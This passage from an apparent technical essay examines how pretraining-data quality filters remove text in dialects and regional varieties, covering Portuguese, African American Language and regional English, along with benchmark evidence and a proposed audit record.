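If the developers can identify the dialect, they can give it its own cutoff, half a standard deviation lower. Identifying the dialect is often harder than setting the cutoff. The main variety has nine times as many pages, so if a classifier labelled 90% of the pages in each variety correctly, half of the pages it labelled as dialect would be in the main variety.

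The same errors can hide the loss from an audit. Before filtering, this classifier would label 18% of pages as dialect, and afterwards 13.2%. The apparent share falls by about a quarter, while the true share falls by 60%. Developers can correct for this if they know how often the classifier labels dialect pages correctly (the hit rate) and how often it wrongly labels other pages as dialect (the false alarm rate):

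true share = (labelled share − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

After filtering, this gives (0.132 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 4%. Developers have to measure both rates on pages that speakers have labelled, and should measure them again after filtering because the mix of pages has changed.

Text in a real dialect may also differ in content. If the dialect's speakers mostly write short forum comments, some of the gap in scores may be justified, and only people who read the dialect can tell how much.

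### European and Brazilian Portuguese

A regional variety gets its own cutoff only if the language identifier has a separate label for it. FineWeb2 separates Standard, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic (though most of the Moroccan documents are mislabelled), but it puts its 200 million Portuguese documents under one label. Vinagre and colleagues report that Brazilian text dominates the Portuguese web. FineWeb2's Portuguese cutoffs are therefore probably based mostly on Brazilian text, but they also apply to European, Angolan and Mozambican pages.

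Vinagre and colleagues adopted these cutoffs for their own corpus. They also removed addresses that ended in ".br" or contained markers such as "/pt-br", but kept sites outside ".pt", where much European Portuguese appears. One variety classifier then labelled 13.6% of the finished corpus as Brazilian, and another labelled 17.1%.

Vinagre and colleagues argue that standard filters discard valid European Portuguese. In a test on one collection, they deleted very short lines and repeated lines from each page before applying the filters. The share of documents that passed rose from 47.2% to 56.7%, and the number from 9.19 million to 10.94 million. So the filters had been rejecting many pages because of menus and other clutter around the text, and better cleaning let those pages pass without any change to the cutoffs. But they didn't run the same test on Brazilian pages, so the result doesn't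 show that the filters treat European pages worse than Brazilian ones.

They also measured the mix of varieties in the finished corpus only. Running the same two classifiers on a sample taken before the quality filter would require little extra work and would give a survival rate for each variety.

The classifier in *Enhancing Portuguese Variety Identification with Cross-Domain Approaches* (2025) suits this kind of audit because its developers masked names and topical words in the training text. It should rely on how a page is written rather than on whether it mentions Lisbon. But it has only two labels, European and Brazilian, and its developers leave African Portuguese to future work. An audit with this classifier would count an Angolan page as European or Brazilian, and wouldn't show if every Angolan page disappeared.

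### African American Language

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, counted documents written in African American Language, a variety of English, across 12 mainly English corpora. Two of their comparisons approximate a survival rate.

C4's list of blocked words removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that an automatic classifier labelled as African American Language. It reduced the total from about 395 million documents to 365 million, and the number with that label from 447,032 to 280,604.

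FineWeb-Edu is a selection from FineWeb. About 0.03% of the documents in a sample of FineWeb had the variety's label, compared with 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, so the variety's pages were about a thirtieth as likely to be kept as the average page.

The labels are unreliable, however. Three native speakers read 1,054 of the labelled texts from C4 and found features of the variety in only 23% of them, even among texts that the classifier had labelled with more than 90% confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. A quality filter should remove those, so some of the thirtyfold fall may be due to correct filtering. The block list also removed many texts that the readers thought unsuitable for a model to generate.

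Deas and colleagues then ran 16 filters on equal numbers of web pages that the classifier had labelled as African American Language and as White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American Language pages a lower average score. That result is hard to dismiss, although the same labelling problem may affect it and a lower average doesn't show how many pages a particular cutoff would remove.

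The text that remains after filtering may also misrepresent the speakers. The readers thought that 51% of the texts in filtered C4 that contained features of the variety were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were company posts imitating the style. At least 12% of the documents labelled as African American Language shared long word sequences with hip hop lyrics. Most filters rated transcripts of ordinary conversation above lyrics and tweets, but few such transcripts are online. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. A lower cutoff could bring in more lyrics and imitations without adding much everyday speech.

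### English from different regions

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, counted the pages that filters removed by region and topic. They found 10.3 million English websites with an "about" page, used that page to infer each site's topic and its owner's location, and ran ten filters on another page from the same site. They could identify a country from the "about" page for 63% of the sites. Web address endings such as ".uk" would have identified one for only about 10%, so an audit by web address alone would miss most of a country's pages.

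The Gopher rules removed 26% of pages from Northern Europe and 31% from Eastern Asia. Removal rates varied much more by topic, from 19% for law to 47% for women's fashion. Quality classifiers also kept some topics at much higher rates than others. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the 10% of pages that scored highest on a classifier modelled on GPT-3's filter, 27% of the pages from news and media sites remained.

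A region can therefore lose text because of what its sites are about. In Eastern Asia, 29% of the sites belonged to a group about products and equipment, which most filters scored low. Even after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and page length, Asian pages still had the lowest scores from all four language identifiers. Some of these pages were partly in another language, and others contained names that the identifiers misclassified as another language.

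With the language identifier CLD2, pages from Eastern Asia were 2.4 times as likely to be removed as pages from Northern Europe. The real gap may be larger, because Lucy and colleagues started with pages that another identifier had already classified as English with more than 50% confidence. Since all these pages are in English, the same regional gap could arise under any per-language cutoff for English.

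### What a trained model knows

Sabolčec and colleagues tested whether using their adapted classifier, which learns from English quality scores, reduces a model's knowledge of other places. They used INCLUDE, whose exam questions cover regional and general knowledge, and the easy version of CulturalBench, which tests knowledge of specific countries' cultures. They compared the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier with a version trained only on English pages and with Turki and colleagues' classifier, which learned directly from examples in many languages.

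On CulturalBench, models with 8 billion parameters scored as follows:

| Selection | China | Japan | France | Brazil | Average of all countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the final training stage | 49.2% | 67.9% | 64.3% | 40.0% | 57.64% |
| Turki and colleagues' classifier | 54.2% | 79.3% | 64.3% | 36.0% | 61.43% |
| Adapted classifier | 57.6% | 71.7% | 57.1% | 40.0% | 61.64% |
| Adapted classifier, English only | 52.5% | 73.6% | 57.1% | 36.0% | 59.31% |

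Sabolčec and colleagues trained separate one-billion-parameter models in Chinese, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The models averaged 35.3% on INCLUDE with Turki and colleagues' classifier, 36.0% with the adapted one and 35.3% with the English-only version. Sabolčec and colleagues conclude that adapting an English classifier doesn't in itself add regional or cultural bias, as long as the original classifier and the embeddings are unbiased.

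The results are compatible with that conclusion, but the test is weak. The CulturalBench country subsets look very small, since their scores would fit 59 questions for China, 53 for Japan, 25 for Brazil and either 14 or 28 for France. The 7.5-point gap in Japan would then come from four questions, and the gap in Brazil from one. The INCLUDE subsets seem to have about 400 to 550 questions each, which gives each score a standard error of about 2 points, as large as most of the differences between the filters.

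The CulturalBench models also shared almost all of their training, since the filtered text made up only about the last 0.7% of it. If a filter discarded every page about Brazilian festivals, the model might still answer questions about them correctly because of the earlier text.

Both comparisons are between filtered datasets. If two classifiers both discard a country's local news, models trained on their selections will do about equally well on questions about that country. Every filter also kept the top 10% of each language, so the results can't show what a global cutoff would do.

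Turki and colleagues' classifier is an awkward baseline on INCLUDE because its examples of good text included INCLUDE questions, so it may favour pages that resemble the test. This makes it more impressive that the adapted classifier kept up, but the baseline's score reflects both how well its filter matches the test and how much regional knowledge the text contains. Messmer and colleagues' check for leaked test questions covered other benchmarks, so it doesn't rule out leaks from INCLUDE.

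Sabolčec and colleagues' main experiments do include unfiltered text. These are the INCLUDE scores for their multilingual models:

| Selection | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality classifier | 28.2% | 30.1% | 38.0% |
| FineWeb2-HQ's separate classifiers | 28.7% | 30.3% | 37.8% |
| Turki and colleagues' classifier | 29.6% | 30.9% | 38.6% |
| Adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier | 29.1% | 30.8% | 38.2% |
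| Adapted DCLM classifier | 29.4% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

The filtered selections did slightly better than unfiltered text in 11 of the 12 comparisons, so filtering shows no sign of having lowered the average score. These comparisons are better evidence than those between filters. But scores could still have fallen in one language without lowering the average, and because INCLUDE also tests general academic knowledge, a model could improve on chemistry while getting worse on local history.

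Messmer and colleagues checked variety differently, by mixing 5% or 10% of unfiltered text back into their selection. They saw no clear improvement on benchmarks and concluded that the selection was diverse enough. But scores on benchmarks of reading, reasoning and school knowledge would hardly change if the selection lost a dialect or food blogs, so the conclusion holds only for what those benchmarks measure.

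A stronger test would compare the filtered selection with a random sample of the same size from the same language, using far more questions, written by people from each country. Suppose that on 20% of the questions, one model is right and the other is wrong. With n questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about √(0.2/n). With 50 questions that is 6.3 points, so a gap smaller than about 13 points could easily be chance. To detect a gap of 3 points, researchers would need about 900 questions per country.

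### A short audit record

For each language, developers could publish:

- the number of distinct documents and tokens after every stage, with each cutoff and the share it removed
- the 20 largest websites and their share of the documents, before and after filtering
- the share of each topic, genre, country and regional variety, before and after, with the error rates of any classifier used to measure it
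- model scores on local questions, with the number of questions and the score of a model trained on a random sample of equal size

Speakers should read about 400 random pages from before filtering and 400 from after, with only a few from any one website. In the invented example, they would find the dialect in about 10% of the first sample and 4% of the second, with standard errors of 1.5 points and 1 point. Samples of this size are enough to detect the loss without a variety classifier. Speakers should also read 100 pages from just above the cutoff and 100 from just below it.

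The readers should include people from the regions and groups that the filter might affect, and several people should read the same pages. Deas and colleagues' three readers agreed fairly well on whether a native speaker had written a text (a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed no more than would be expected by chance on whether a text reinforced stereotypes. Developers should publish such disagreement, because averaging the readers' judgments would hide it.

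It is best to decide what results would change a cutoff before anyone sees them. These are reasonable starting points:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Speakers call more of the pages just below the cutoff good than speakers of other languages do at theirs | Lower the cutoff |
| Most pages just above the cutoff are spam or in the wrong language | Raise the cutoff, or fix the language labels first |
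| A group keeps less than half the share that the language keeps, and readers find its pages equally good | Give the group its own cutoff if its pages are identifiable; otherwise retrain the scorer, and loosen the language's cutoff until then |
| The missing pages were never crawled or had the wrong label | Leave the cutoff alone and look for other sources or a better identifier |
| The model does worse on a country's questions than one trained on a random sample | Read the removed pages about that country, and lower the cutoff if they hold the missing knowledge |
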